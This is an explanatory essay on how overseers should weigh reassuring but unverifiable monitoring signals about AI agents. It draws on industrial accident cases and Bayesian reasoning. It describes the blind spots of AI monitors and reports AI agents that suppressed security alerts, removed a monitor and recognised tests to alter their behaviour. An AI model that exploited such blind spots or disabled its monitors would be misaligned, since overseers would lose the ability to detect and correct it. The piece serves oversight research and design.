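# Trusting Monitoring Signals That Cannot Be Checked in the Oversight of AI

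## What a monitoring signal is and what makes one impossible to check

People who oversee AI systems learn about them largely through instruments. A monitoring signal is any reading, alert, absence of alerts, test result or report that someone uses to judge a system's condition. A signal is a reassuring reading if it indicates, or someone takes it to indicate, that nothing is wrong. Operators of power plants and aircraft have long had to act on reassuring readings they could not confirm. The same problem now arises with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by issuing commands, editing files and using other software with little human involvement.

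Suppose a company lets an AI agent work on its software for a week. A second AI model, the monitor, processes a record of the agent's actions and raises an alert if it finds a serious violation, such as sending confidential data outside the company. On Friday evening the list of alerts is empty. Before Monday, the person or body responsible for the decision, called the overseer, must decide whether the agent may keep running. Before the week began, the overseer put the probability of a serious violation that week at 10%. This is the prior, the probability someone gives to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. Earlier trials showed that the monitor misses 10% of violations and never raises a false alert. The overseer does not know whether the list is empty because the agent behaved well, because the monitor missed a violation, or because the monitor had stopped working on Tuesday.

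### From the true state to the overseer's belief

The late safety researcher Richard Cook pointed out that people who run software never see the software itself, only screens from which they infer the rest. *Your lying virtual eyes*, a Surfing Complexity blog post about sensor failures, describes his idea of a "line of representation". The people are above the line, the technical system is below it, and only displays and keyboards connect them.

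In the company's case there are several steps between the two. The true state is whether the agent committed a violation. A sensor, here the action log, captures some trace of that state. Processing turns the trace into a verdict when the monitor examines the log and either flags it or does not. The display is the list of alerts, from which the overseer forms a belief about the week. Any link between these steps can fail while the display still reads "safe".

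A sensor may miss an event or record a related fact instead. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a lamp showed that a relief valve's actuator had no power, and operators concluded that the valve had shut. Software monitors have similar limits by design. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that approves or blocks the actions of the company's coding agent in place of a human user. File reads and edits inside the project folder skip the check. For other actions, the check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the results that tools return, along with the agent's own explanations, which the agent could use to argue for approval. As a result, the check cannot distinguish a job number the agent found in a real query from one it made up. When the check blocks nothing, that result reflects only the material it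 received.

Processing can fail even on complete material. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a jury of three language models grade security analyses with access to the original code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer. The jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Designers also choose how readily a monitor raises an alert. Anthropic's check begins with a fast filter that let through 6.6% of a set of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the filter flags, cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions let through to 17%. The same log can therefore produce an alert or none, depending on a setting the overseer may never see.

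A monitor's verdicts can also fail to reach the display. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during coding tasks. One suppressed security alerts and the other removed a monitor. If alerts stop for a reason like that, the list looks the same as it does in a week with nothing to report.

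Sometimes the display is accurate but the person watching it has stopped paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless. But when researchers replaced one request per session with a plainly dangerous command, testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

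Li and colleagues describe their own version of this chain, which runs from a model's internal computation through its reasoning and output to a monitor's verdict. Because evidence for one link does not establish another, they recommend that anyone making a claim about oversight mark each link the claim needs as supported, unsupported or assumed. On Friday evening the overseer has support for the processing link, at least for violations that resemble those in the earlier trials. The overseer is assuming that the log was complete and that an alert could have reached the list that week.

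### The signals in use in 2026

A company overseeing an agent has more to go on than one list of alerts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, interviewed 25 experts for a report that it summarises in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. It found developers drawing on a portfolio of techniques. The main signals are these:

- Action logs record what an agent did: the commands it issued, the files it changed, the outside services it called.
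- Chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes it as a window into a system's decision-making, and cites recent evidence that the view is getting worse in the most advanced systems.
- Monitor alerts come from a second system that processes the logs, the reasoning text or both. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models as monitors during training, evaluation and deployment, as METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes. The absence of an alert is a signal as well.
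- Behavioural tests put a model in a staged situation and record what it does. AISI reports that the most advanced models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.
- Readings of internal activations look for patterns in the numbers a model computes between input and output, usually with a small classifier called a probe.
- Developers' reports are a company's own account of its tests, safeguards and incidents.

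Developers combine these signals. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that starts with activation probes. It passes suspicious cases first to models that examine reasoning and tool use, then to agents that investigate the whole transcript, and finally to human responders.

Monitorability is how well someone can detect an AI system's misbehaviour from its actions, outputs and reasoning text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* explains that it depends on both the monitor and the agent. A monitor that did well on last year's agent may do worse on its successor if the successor's reasoning is harder to follow.

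### Three ways to check a reading

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the speedometer as a simple example of a device that makes oversight possible. A driver who distrusts it can inspect directly by looking out at the road, compare the reading with a second source such as a satellite navigator, or check it against the outcome by seeing how long the journey takes. For most instruments, at least one of these checks is easy. An overseer of AI agents may be unable to do any of them in time.

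The first obstacle to direct inspection is volume. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them. People also use agents largely so that nobody has to follow each step. Inspection gets harder with more agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases where a reviewer can read every agent's log and still struggle to work out what happened, because the planning and communication are scattered across many logs. Overseers also want to know things that are not actions, such as what an agent is aiming at. That information lies in the agent's internal state, and a probe that reports on that state is another instrument with its own chain of links. AISI's experts disagreed about whether designs that reason entirely in hidden internal states will replace today's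 text-based reasoning. If these designs do replace it, overseers will lose one of their strongest current sources of oversight.

To check a monitoring signal, an overseer needs access to a second source that is independent of the first. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agent systems and found monitoring traces clearly visible in 37 of them, but the independence of whoever validates the work in only 4. They chose documents rich in technical detail and saw only what was public, so the count shows that outsiders can seldom tell whether a validator is independent, not that independent validators are rare inside companies. They also warn that the system that acted may write both the explanation and the validation of its own action, in which case the two documents amount to one source. Often, someone other than the overseer holds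 the best evidence. For example, a developer may keep the full reasoning text and release a summary. Li and colleagues point out that summarising can remove the hesitation and self-correction that a monitor would need, and can add a coherence that the original lacked.

Waiting for the outcome works well when errors are frequent, visible and reversible. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents can take consequential actions that nobody can roll back, which limits how far overseers can rely on emergency switches and reversals. Errors can also stay hidden, since a stolen password may go unused for months. Manheim and Homewood note that even searching old logs helps only if the procedure can identify what happened. A week without visible damage therefore gives the overseer another reassuring signal to interpret.

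An alert prompts someone to investigate. Business Today reports that when a model reached the live internet in September 2026, OpenAI's system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When there is no alert, no one opens the transcript unless a rule tells them to, so people check reassuring readings least.

A signal is unverifiable if the overseer cannot confirm that it is true, by direct inspection or from an independent source, in time to act. This depends on who is checking the signal and when. The developer may be able to confirm within days a signal that a customer or regulator could not check in a year.

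### False, uninformative and unconfirmed readings

A reading is false if it indicates safety when the system is unsafe. If the agent sent out confidential files on Wednesday and the monitor missed it, Friday's empty list is false, though the monitor may still be good.

A reading is uninformative if it would have looked the same whether or not the agent behaved well. For example, if the alert channel is switched off, the list of alerts is empty every week. The empty list is accurate in weeks when the agent behaves well, but even then it isn't evidence of good behavior.

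A reading is unconfirmed if nobody has checked it against anything else. It may still be good evidence, even if the overseer has no way to confirm it, because that depends on how well the instrument works. For example, a household asleep under a smoke detector has an unconfirmed reading all night. The detector's silence is good evidence that there is no smoke if the detector works, but it is no evidence if the battery is dead. The household can't tell which is true by listening, but someone who pressed the test button last week has a reason to trust the silence.

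### Misses, false alarms and silent failures

The miss rate is the share of real problems that a working monitor fails to flag. A false alarm is a flag on something harmless. A silent failure, which engineers call a dangerous undetected failure, is a fault that leaves an instrument reading "safe" regardless of the true state.

Anthropic has published figures for the first two. In one study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among the agent's ordinary requests, and the company ran its automated check on the same commands. In a separate evaluation, it ran the check on 52 dangerous actions that its agent had actually attempted for employees and on 10,000 ordinary actions. The counts in the table's first row were calculated from that evaluation's percentages, and the last row is hypothetical.

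| Who or what did the checking | Real problems | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check, actions from real sessions | 52 | about 43 | about 9 (17%) | 10,000 | about 40 (0.4%) |
| Automated check, planted commands | 1,053 | 937 | 116 (11%) | not reported | not reported |
| Human testers, planted commands | 1,053 | 143 | 910 (86%) | not reported | not reported |
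| The same check after a silent failure | 52 | 0 | 52 | 10,000 | 0 |

The dead monitor in the last row has the best false-alarm record of the four, and an overseer who judged monitors by how rarely they interrupt would pick it. Counting alerts would not reveal that the monitor is dead, because missed violations produce no alerts. Measuring a miss rate requires violations that someone already knows about.

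The miss rate also depends on what is being checked. The automated check missed 11% of planted commands and 17% of the agent's real overreaching. The second figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The strengthened check missed 7% of attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had written to defeat it, but Anthropic cautions against reading that as the miss rate on real traffic. The 10% miss rate in the company's case is therefore realistic for a working monitor, while the absence of any false alarms is a simplification. Neither number accounts for the chance that the monitor was not working at all.

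### Trusting too much and trusting too little

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when the risks require it. They argue that the most demanding form of oversight calls for appropriate reliance, which means both intervening when the system errs and leaving it alone when it works.

Trusting too much means treating the empty list as proof, and perhaps giving the agent wider access based on a channel that nobody tested. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

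Dismissing good evidence can do as much damage as trusting bad evidence, though it looks more prudent. Suppose an overseer switched off the automated check because nobody could verify that the commands it didn't flag were safe, and went back to approving every action by hand. By Anthropic's figures, the overseer would go from missing 11% of dangerous commands to missing 86%. There is some reason to doubt these figures, since Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers worked in a test environment where none of their own projects were at stake. Anthropic also still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But it is right to compare the two methods, because the alternative to an imperfect signal is usually another imperfect signal. The company's overseer could also stop the agent every week on principle. That would prevent violations but lose all the agent's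 useful work in the nine weeks out of ten when, by the overseer's own estimate, it would have done nothing wrong.

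## How instruments have read safe while the plant was failing

Whether to believe Friday's empty list depends partly on how instruments fail. Industrial accidents are the best-documented record of such failures, because investigators could later compare what operators had seen with what the plant had been doing. In each case below, a link broke somewhere between the plant's true state and the operators' belief about it. Which link broke matters, because a check that catches a frozen gauge may miss a crashed alarm program.

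| Accident | Link that broke | What operators saw | What was true | How long the gap lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, relief valve | The sensor recorded a related fact | A lamp indicating that the power to open the valve was off | The valve was stuck open | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| Texas City | The level was outside the sensor's range | A level of 8 to 9 feet, slowly falling | A level that rose to 158 feet | More than 8 hours |
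| Buncefield | The sensor froze | A steady level, below every alarm | A tank filling, then overflowing | About 3 hours |
| North American blackout | Alarm processing stopped | No new alarms | Power lines failing one after another | Nearly 90 minutes |
| Three Mile Island, pressure spike | Staff misread a correct display | A sharp spike on a pressure chart | A hydrogen explosion | Over 30 hours for most of the staff |

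### Three Mile Island, 1979

The Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was running at 97% power when the pumps feeding water to its steam generators stopped 36 seconds after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so when they lost their water supply, the reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened on top of the pressurizer, a tank that absorbs such changes. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear reaction. Pressure fell again, and at 13 seconds the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open.

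The operators thought the valve was shut because its lamp correctly showed that the power to open it was off. The control room had no instrument that measured the valve's position. Over the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of cooling water escaped, more than a third of what the system held.

A second instrument, the pressurizer level gauge, also misled the operators. The plant had no direct measurement of the water level in the core, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer. According to their manuals and training, the core was full if the pressurizer held enough water. Devanney's *A Little Background* explains that this rule fails when there is a leak at the top of the pressurizer. Falling pressure lets water in the core boil, and the steam pushes water up into the pressurizer. A dip in the connecting pipe stops the steam from following. The pressurizer level therefore rose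 while the core was losing water.

Two emergency pumps had started automatically two minutes into the accident, adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. About two and a half minutes later, an operator, Edward Frederick, shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute because the level suggested that the system was about to overfill. If the crew had left the pumps running, the accident would have been minor. The lamp correctly reflected the power supply and the gauge correctly measured the pressurizer, but the operators were using each to judge something it did not measure.

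The crew had other evidence of a leak. The pipe that carried the valve's discharge to a drain tank had a temperature sensor. One emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign that the relief valve was open. Another called for closing a backup valve, the block valve, at 130°F. But the relief valve or another valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the pipe often registered about 198°F on ordinary days. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, recalled readings of around 230°F that morning and attributed them to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. The recorded temperature reached 285°F.

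The plant's staff had tolerated a small leak, so normal readings were already close to alarming ones. Zewe's explanation was reasonable for the first few minutes. It also implied that the pipe would soon cool, and a crew that checked whether it did would have had grounds to reject the explanation.

An alarm for high water in the sump of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor, went off 11 minutes into the accident. The building's temperature and pressure rose soon afterwards. An hour in, the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water. The crew had to notice these signs amid about 100 alarms that had gone off on the control panel within minutes. Craig Faust, another operator, later said of the panel, "It wasn't giving us any useful information." At eight minutes, he found for himself that two valves were blocking the emergency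 water supply to the steam generators. Two lights on the panel had shown this correctly from the start. A maintenance tag hung over one light, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other.

Around 6 a.m. a representative of the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, asked on a conference call whether the block valve was shut. The operators closed it at 6:22, though who prompted them is still disputed. Frederick said in one account that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it, and in another that the crew could think of nothing else to try. Closing the valve stopped the leak, and it was an easy, reversible step that did not depend on a diagnosis. Pressure began to recover, but the core had already started to overheat, and parts of it later reached 3,500 to 4,000°F.

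An overseer can ask what event produces any given signal. A dashboard might mark an agent's access to a database as revoked when someone sends the command, or only when the database starts refusing the agent. Anthropic's automated check has the same limit as the first kind of dashboard, because it sees an agent's commands but not their results.

### The same failure at Davis-Besse, 1977

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nearly identical Babcock & Wilcox reactor in Ohio. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, traced the fault to a relay missing from the valve's control circuit. Here too the control room had no direct indication of the valve's position, and the crew assumed it had closed. Six minutes in, they stopped the emergency pumps because the pressurizer was nearly full. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that night, writes in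 *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that five licensed operators took part in that decision or went along with it.

The Davis-Besse crew recovered by noticing readings that did not fit together. Pressure was falling while the pressurizer level stayed high, a combination their training simulator could not produce. At nine minutes, the pressure stopped falling although nobody had done anything. About a minute later, Derivan realised that the water in the core must be boiling, which explained both facts. He still did not know where the water was going. In Devanney's account, Derivan learned at 23 minutes that pressure in the containment building was rising, which only a leak could cause. He identified the relief valve as the source and ordered the block valve closed. The NRC recorded reactor pressure falling from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch over about 21 minutes,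 which suggests the leak ended slightly earlier than Devanney says.

The decisive cue was also available to the operators at Three Mile Island. When temperature and pressure rose in the containment building, they turned on fans and cooling equipment to lower them, without asking why they had risen.

Davis-Besse was also lucky to be starting up, at 9% of full power, so the core produced far less heat and the water never fell low enough to do serious damage. Bert Dunn, who led work on emergency core cooling at Babcock & Wilcox, warned his company in February 1978 that the same event at full power would probably have uncovered the core. The company did not send its customers the revised instructions he proposed. Three days after the Three Mile Island accident began, Derivan recognised it from a television report and could not understand why the crew there had not known about the one at Davis-Besse.

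The Davis-Besse crew's method carries over to AI agents reasonably well. The crew checked instruments unrelated to the valve for effects that a leak must have. An agent that sends confidential files out of a company also produces network traffic, which someone can measure without consulting the agent's log or the monitor's alerts.

### A level outside the instrument's range

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a 170-foot tower for separating liquid hydrocarbons while restarting it. Liquid escaped through a vent stack and ignited, and the explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes a level transmitter that covered a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower and could not measure levels above about nine feet.

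The night shift had already filled the tower past that point. The transmitter read 99% of its span when the true level was 13 feet. One alarm went off at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion. A second alarm, wired independently and set slightly higher, never sounded, and nobody noticed that it hadn't. The day shift resumed filling at 9:51 a.m. with the outlet valve closed.

| Time | Level displayed | True level, calculated afterwards |
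|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet (93%) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet (88%) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet (80%) | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet (78%) | 158 feet |

The displayed level fell because liquid had completely covered the instrument. The reading then depended on the liquid's density instead of its height, and the liquid was becoming less dense as a furnace heated it. The instrument was also miscalibrated. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* notes that the settings came from data sheets that probably dated from 1975. A correctly calibrated instrument might at least have stayed at the top of its scale.

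The operator at the control board had seen the level drop as the tower warmed during earlier start-ups. He believed the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's range, so a slow decline from 97% to 79% looked normal to him.

He had no easy way to check. The sight glass, a window for seeing the level directly, had not worked for several years, and operators had reported it as unreadable. Comparing the flows would have exposed the problem, but the operator's screen showed the flow out of the unit and not the flow in. At 10:10 a.m. pumps were sending 20,000 barrels a day into the tower, and the flow meter showed 4,100 leaving. Even the 4,100 was an error, since the outlet valve was shut, but the two figures still implied that the unit was accumulating more than 600 barrels an hour, which is hard to reconcile with a falling level.

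In 2015, a leak at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut caused a gauge to give a falsely reassuring reading. Lochbaum (2016), in *Command and Control*, a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, recounts that operators who were losing reactor water checked a drain tank where it might have gone. The gauge read minus 9%, below empty, so they looked elsewhere. Water was pouring into the tank, and the rising pressure had pushed the gauge's float down. The leak lasted about three hours and released some 16,570 gallons. The impossible reading should have made the operators doubt the gauge immediately, but it was consistent with the tank not being the problem.

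The company's monitor could be outside its range in the same way. If its trials left out a kind of violation, it may score that violation as low as an ordinary file edit.

### A frozen gauge and a disabled backup

Nine months after Texas City, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot north of London. Tank 912 had been filling since 6:50 p.m. on 10 December 2005. At 3:05 the next morning its level display stopped changing, although petrol was still flowing in. Three alarms depended on the same gauge, and none sounded because the reading had frozen below their trigger levels. *Buncefield*, the account by the COMAH Competent Authority, the site's safety and environmental regulators, puts the start of the overflow at 5:37 a.m. or earlier. The vapour exploded just after 6:01. By then more than 250,000 litres had escaped. Over 40 people were injured, and nobody died.

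A separate switch should have shut off the flow when the level got too high. Its test lever had to be padlocked in the working position, but the maintenance contractor's staff thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and did not fit it. After each periodic test, which was meant to keep the switch reliable, they left the lever either in the inoperable position or free to drop into it. The regulators also noted that the site depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often inoperable. Nobody in management considered the two problems together.

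The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called the contractor, who never properly identified the cause. They did not enter the episodes in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

A simple calculation would have shown that the display was wrong. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) gives the filling rate as 550 cubic metres an hour, at which the tank should have been full by 5:20 a.m. For every hour the reading stayed flat, 550,000 litres were unaccounted for, about 9% of the tank's capacity. But the supervisors had no independent reading of the flow in that pipeline, and did not know that it rose to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.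 Tanks could also fill from a pipeline while supplying road tankers, so a steady level was possible. And the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others on the only screen.

Software could have made the comparison for them. The regulators say that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm if a tank's level did not match its filling data. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, reports that the installed system already had such a function but that nobody had set it up correctly for Tank 912 that night. The accounts differ on whether the site had the function, but in both, the site was not using a known method of catching the fault.

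The overseer of an agent can make a similar comparison by counting actions. If the agent's own servers recorded 10,000 actions in a week and the monitor processed 4,000, the empty list of flagged actions covers less than half the work. Equal totals would rule out the possibility that the monitor stopped partway through the week, but they would not prove that it judged the actions well.

### Alarm software that stopped without notice

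About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power on 14 August 2003. The trouble began in northern Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. A joint US-Canadian government task force investigated and reported in 2004 that the alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room had stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m. The program gave no sign that it had stopped. Operators relied on it to alert them to changes, so when no new alarms arrived, they assumed the grid was in order.

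Three major transmission lines sagged into trees and failed between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., and each failure pushed more current through the remaining lines. The operators did not realize until about 3:42 that their alarms had stopped working, and by the time they understood the state of the grid, they could do little before the large cascade began soon after 4 p.m.

FirstEnergy's operators had received hints. At 2:32 p.m. a neighbouring utility called about a line that had briefly failed and come back. The operators had no alarm for it, but the call did not lead them to suspect the alarm program. At 2:41 an automatic page alerted the computer support staff that the server running the alarms had failed. The system had moved its programs, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The support staff finished restarting the server at 3:08, but the alarms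 were still not working, and the staff did not ask the operators about them. As with the two servers, several instruments failed together on Air France flight 447 in 2009, when ice blocked its airspeed probes.

The accident required two mistakes. The software's designers had made a failed alarm program look the same as a working one with no alarms to report, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. A message every minute confirming that alarms could still get through would have distinguished the two cases. If the operators had known at 2:15 that the program was down, they could have watched the lines on their other screens, which were slow but still working.

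FirstEnergy's case is the closest of these to the company's Friday evening, because in both the reassuring sign is that no alerts arrive. The overseer needs a way to learn that alerts have stopped that doesn't depend on the monitor. A software bug is not the only possible cause, since OpenAI has disclosed that one of its agents had suppressed security alerts.

### Real warnings dismissed as faults

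People who know that instruments fail can use that knowledge to explain away bad news. At 1:50 p.m. on the day of the Three Mile Island accident, hydrogen from the overheated core exploded in the containment building. A pen recorder showed the pressure there jump to about 28 pounds per square inch and drop back within seconds, and several people in the control room heard a thud.

Most of those who saw the trace decided that a stray electrical pulse had moved the pen, because they could think of nothing that would raise the pressure in so large a building so quickly. Others thought the thud was a ventilation damper slamming shut. But the building's emergency sprays had come on at the same moment. They would start only if at least two of three separately wired pressure sensors registered a rise, so a pulse in one wire could not have started them, though it could have moved the pen.

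Two supervisors, Joe Chwastyk and Brian Mehler, worked this out from the sprays that afternoon, and it frightened them both. Investigators could never establish how much the two men told their superiors. Most of the staff did not learn what the spike meant until late Thursday night or Friday, after a coolant sample had shown heavy damage to the core. If they had understood it on Wednesday, they would have known that the core had been uncovered for a long time.

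Lochbaum describes similar mistakes at later plants. At Perry, in Ohio, in 1986, workers were warming beds of charcoal when two temperature sensors climbed to 250°F, the top of their scale. The staff concluded that the sensors had failed. A technician connected equipment with a wider range and got readings above 1,000°F. He also saw smoke, which he and his colleagues attributed to smouldering insulation on the sensors' wires. They did not accept that the charcoal was on fire until the following morning. At Seabrook, in New Hampshire, in 2012, two gauges in the same cooling-water basin disagreed by about a foot, with one showing the level above the legal minimum and the other below it. The operators decided that the low gauge was faulty. It took them five weeks to find that the faulty one was the high gauge.

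Doubting an alarming reading can be reasonable. Lochbaum also lists two reactors that shut down automatically in 2015 because of false signals. On the morning of the Three Mile Island accident, an air sample from a nearby town appeared to contain radioactive iodine, but a more sensitive analysis found none. The Seabrook operators' mistake was to doubt only one gauge and choose the explanation that required no action. When two instruments disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which.

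Chwastyk and Mehler used a better method. They asked what else would be true if the spike were noise, and found that the sprays ruled noise out. An overseer who suspects that an alert about an agent is false can do the same, by looking for a record that would differ depending on whether the violation was real or the monitor misfired. If nobody can name such a record, the overseer is only guessing that the alert is false.

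### Selection and hindsight

Investigations follow accidents, so their reports record cases in which instruments misled people and omit the far larger number of days on which the same instruments were right. Nobody knows, for example, how often the lamp at Three Mile Island went off when the valve had in fact closed. An overseer therefore cannot calculate a failure rate from these cases or use them to raise or lower the 10% miss rate of the company's monitor.

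A few of the sources give part of the missing count. *Root causes of the Three Mile Island accident* (Rosztoczy, 2019) reports that relief valves had failed to close seven times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before 1979. Including Three Mile Island, that makes eight failures, one of which led to a destroyed core. The Buncefield gauge stuck about once a week for more than three months, and most of those episodes ended harmlessly. Both counts suggest that valves and gauges fail much more often than accidents happen, which is a reason to record small failures. But people compiled these counts because of the accidents, so the counts are not typical of valves or gauges either.

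Hindsight is a separate problem, because investigators who know the outcome can pick out of a hundred alarms the one that mattered. One way to correct for this is to check whether the same sign also appeared on days when nothing went wrong. At Texas City the temperature rose by 73°F an hour on the morning of the explosion, against a limit of 50°F. Yet in most of the 19 start-ups over the previous five years it had risen by more than 100°F an hour. The fatal start-up was gentler than usual, so its heating rate would not have set it apart as dangerous. The mismatch between the flows in and out is a better candidate for a warning sign, because recognizing it takes only arithmetic and doesn't depend on knowing how the day ended.

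The Davis-Besse crew found the leak without the benefit of hindsight, which shows that operators could interpret the cues in real time, at least in the case of one crew on one night with a cooler reactor.

Experts still disagree about what the Three Mile Island operators should have seen. Rosztoczy, a former NRC official, thinks they could have recognised the leak from the drain-pipe temperature, the water in the sump, the containment readings or the shaking pumps. He places the root causes earlier, with designers who never analysed what a stuck relief valve would do and never told the valve's manufacturer that it had a safety function. Derivan blames the manufacturer's training, in which operators learned to cut the emergency pumps when the pressurizer filled, and failed their examinations if they did not. He is defending a decision he made himself, but his argument is good because it is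 hard to explain by individual carelessness why about a dozen operators at two plants did the same thing 18 months apart.

The mechanism still holds despite the objection. One case is enough to show that a lamp wired to a power supply can mislead anyone who reads it as a valve position, and the wiring can be checked before any accident. An overseer can use these cases as a list of faults to look for in a particular monitor, but needs other evidence to estimate how likely each fault is.

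### Direct indication of valve position

A relief valve had also stuck open in August 1974 at Beznau, a Westinghouse reactor in Switzerland. Pressure dropped and the pressurizer level stayed high, as later happened in Ohio and Pennsylvania. The Beznau operators identified the open valve in about 3 minutes. In a comment on Devanney's article, Derivan says they could do this because the control room had a mechanical indicator of the valve's position, and they only had to look at it. The crew in Ohio had to work out that the valve was open, which took about 20 minutes, and the crew in Pennsylvania, who relied on the lamp, took 142. The three plants differed in other ways, so these times are not a controlled comparison.

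After the earlier failures, according to Rosztoczy, Babcock & Wilcox's plants instead left the valve unchanged and added an indicator light to the control room. The light showed that a signal had been sent, but not whether the valve had closed.

According to *Task II.D*, the NRC required every reactor with an operating licence, and every applicant for one, to show the position of its relief and safety valves in the control room after the accident. Plants also had to test those valves under the full range of operating and accident conditions. A position indicator can still stick or lose power, but operators no longer had to infer from a valve's power supply whether it had moved.

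Overseers of AI agents can sometimes make the same change. For example, they can query the database to check whether a record is gone instead of relying on the log entry for the deletion command. But they cannot check directly what an agent is aiming at.

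## How far a reassuring reading should change an overseer's mind

An overseer can learn from accident reports which faults to look for, but not how much Friday's empty list should reassure them. To work that out, they need to estimate how likely a violation was before the week began, and how likely the list was to stay empty if there was a violation and if there wasn't. Bayes' rule combines these estimates into the posterior, the probability of a violation given that the list is empty.

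### Counting the silent weeks

With a 10% prior, the agent commits a serious violation in 100 of every 1,000 weeks like the company's and behaves well in the other 900. We assume for now that the overseer knows the monitor is working. The monitor misses 10% of violations, so it stays silent in 10 of the 100 bad weeks. It never raises a false alert, so it also stays silent in all 900 good weeks. Violations therefore occur in 10 of the 910 silent weeks, or 1.1%.

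The other 90 weeks drop out because the monitor raised an alert in each of them, and the overseer knows that this week was not one of those. The same steps written as a formula are:

posterior = (prior × chance of silence given a violation) ÷ (overall chance of silence)

= (0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.011

Writing the rule in terms of odds separates what the overseer already believed from what the monitor added. Before the week, the odds were 9 to 1 that there would be no violation. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a reading is if the system is safe than if it is not. For the empty list, it is 1 divided by 0.1, or 10. Multiplying the two gives odds of 90 to 1, or the same 1.1% chance of a violation. An overseer who started at even odds would move to 10 to 1 after seeing the same list, and would still give a violation a 9% chance.

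False alarms barely affect this result. If the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of harmless weeks, the likelihood ratio for silence would fall only from 10 to 9.5. False alarms matter far more when the overseer has to decide whether to believe an alert.

### The ceiling set by silent failure

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the monitor has failed silently. In 200 of the 1,000 weeks, the monitor has failed and the list is empty whatever the agent does. Those 200 weeks include 20 with violations. In the other 800 weeks, the monitor works and misses 8 of the 80 violations. The list is therefore empty in 928 weeks, 28 of them with a violation, so the posterior probability of a violation is 3.0%.

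Of those 28 undetected violations, 20 went undetected because the monitor had silently failed and only 8 because a working monitor missed them. Improving the monitor's judgement can remove the 8 but not the 20. If f is the chance of silent failure and m is the miss rate of a working monitor, then the chance of silence in a week with a violation is f + (1 − f)m, and the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by that sum. However small m becomes, the ratio can never exceed 1/f, which is 5 when the chance of silent failure is 20%.

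| Monitor | Chance of silence if there was a violation | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly working, misses 10% | 10% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 20% chance of silent failure, otherwise misses 10% | 28% | 3.6 | 3.0% |
| 20% chance of silent failure, otherwise misses nothing | 20% | 5 | 2.2% |
| 10% chance of silent failure, otherwise misses 10% | 19% | 5.3 | 2.1% |
| Certainly dead | 100% | 1 | 10% |

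The third and fourth rows compare two ways to improve the monitor. Making it perfect while it works lowers the posterior from 3.0% to 2.2%. Halving the chance of silent failure lowers it slightly further, to 2.1%, and may take much less work if all it requires is a regular check that alerts can still get through. In the last row, the monitor adds no information, so the posterior stays at the 10% prior.

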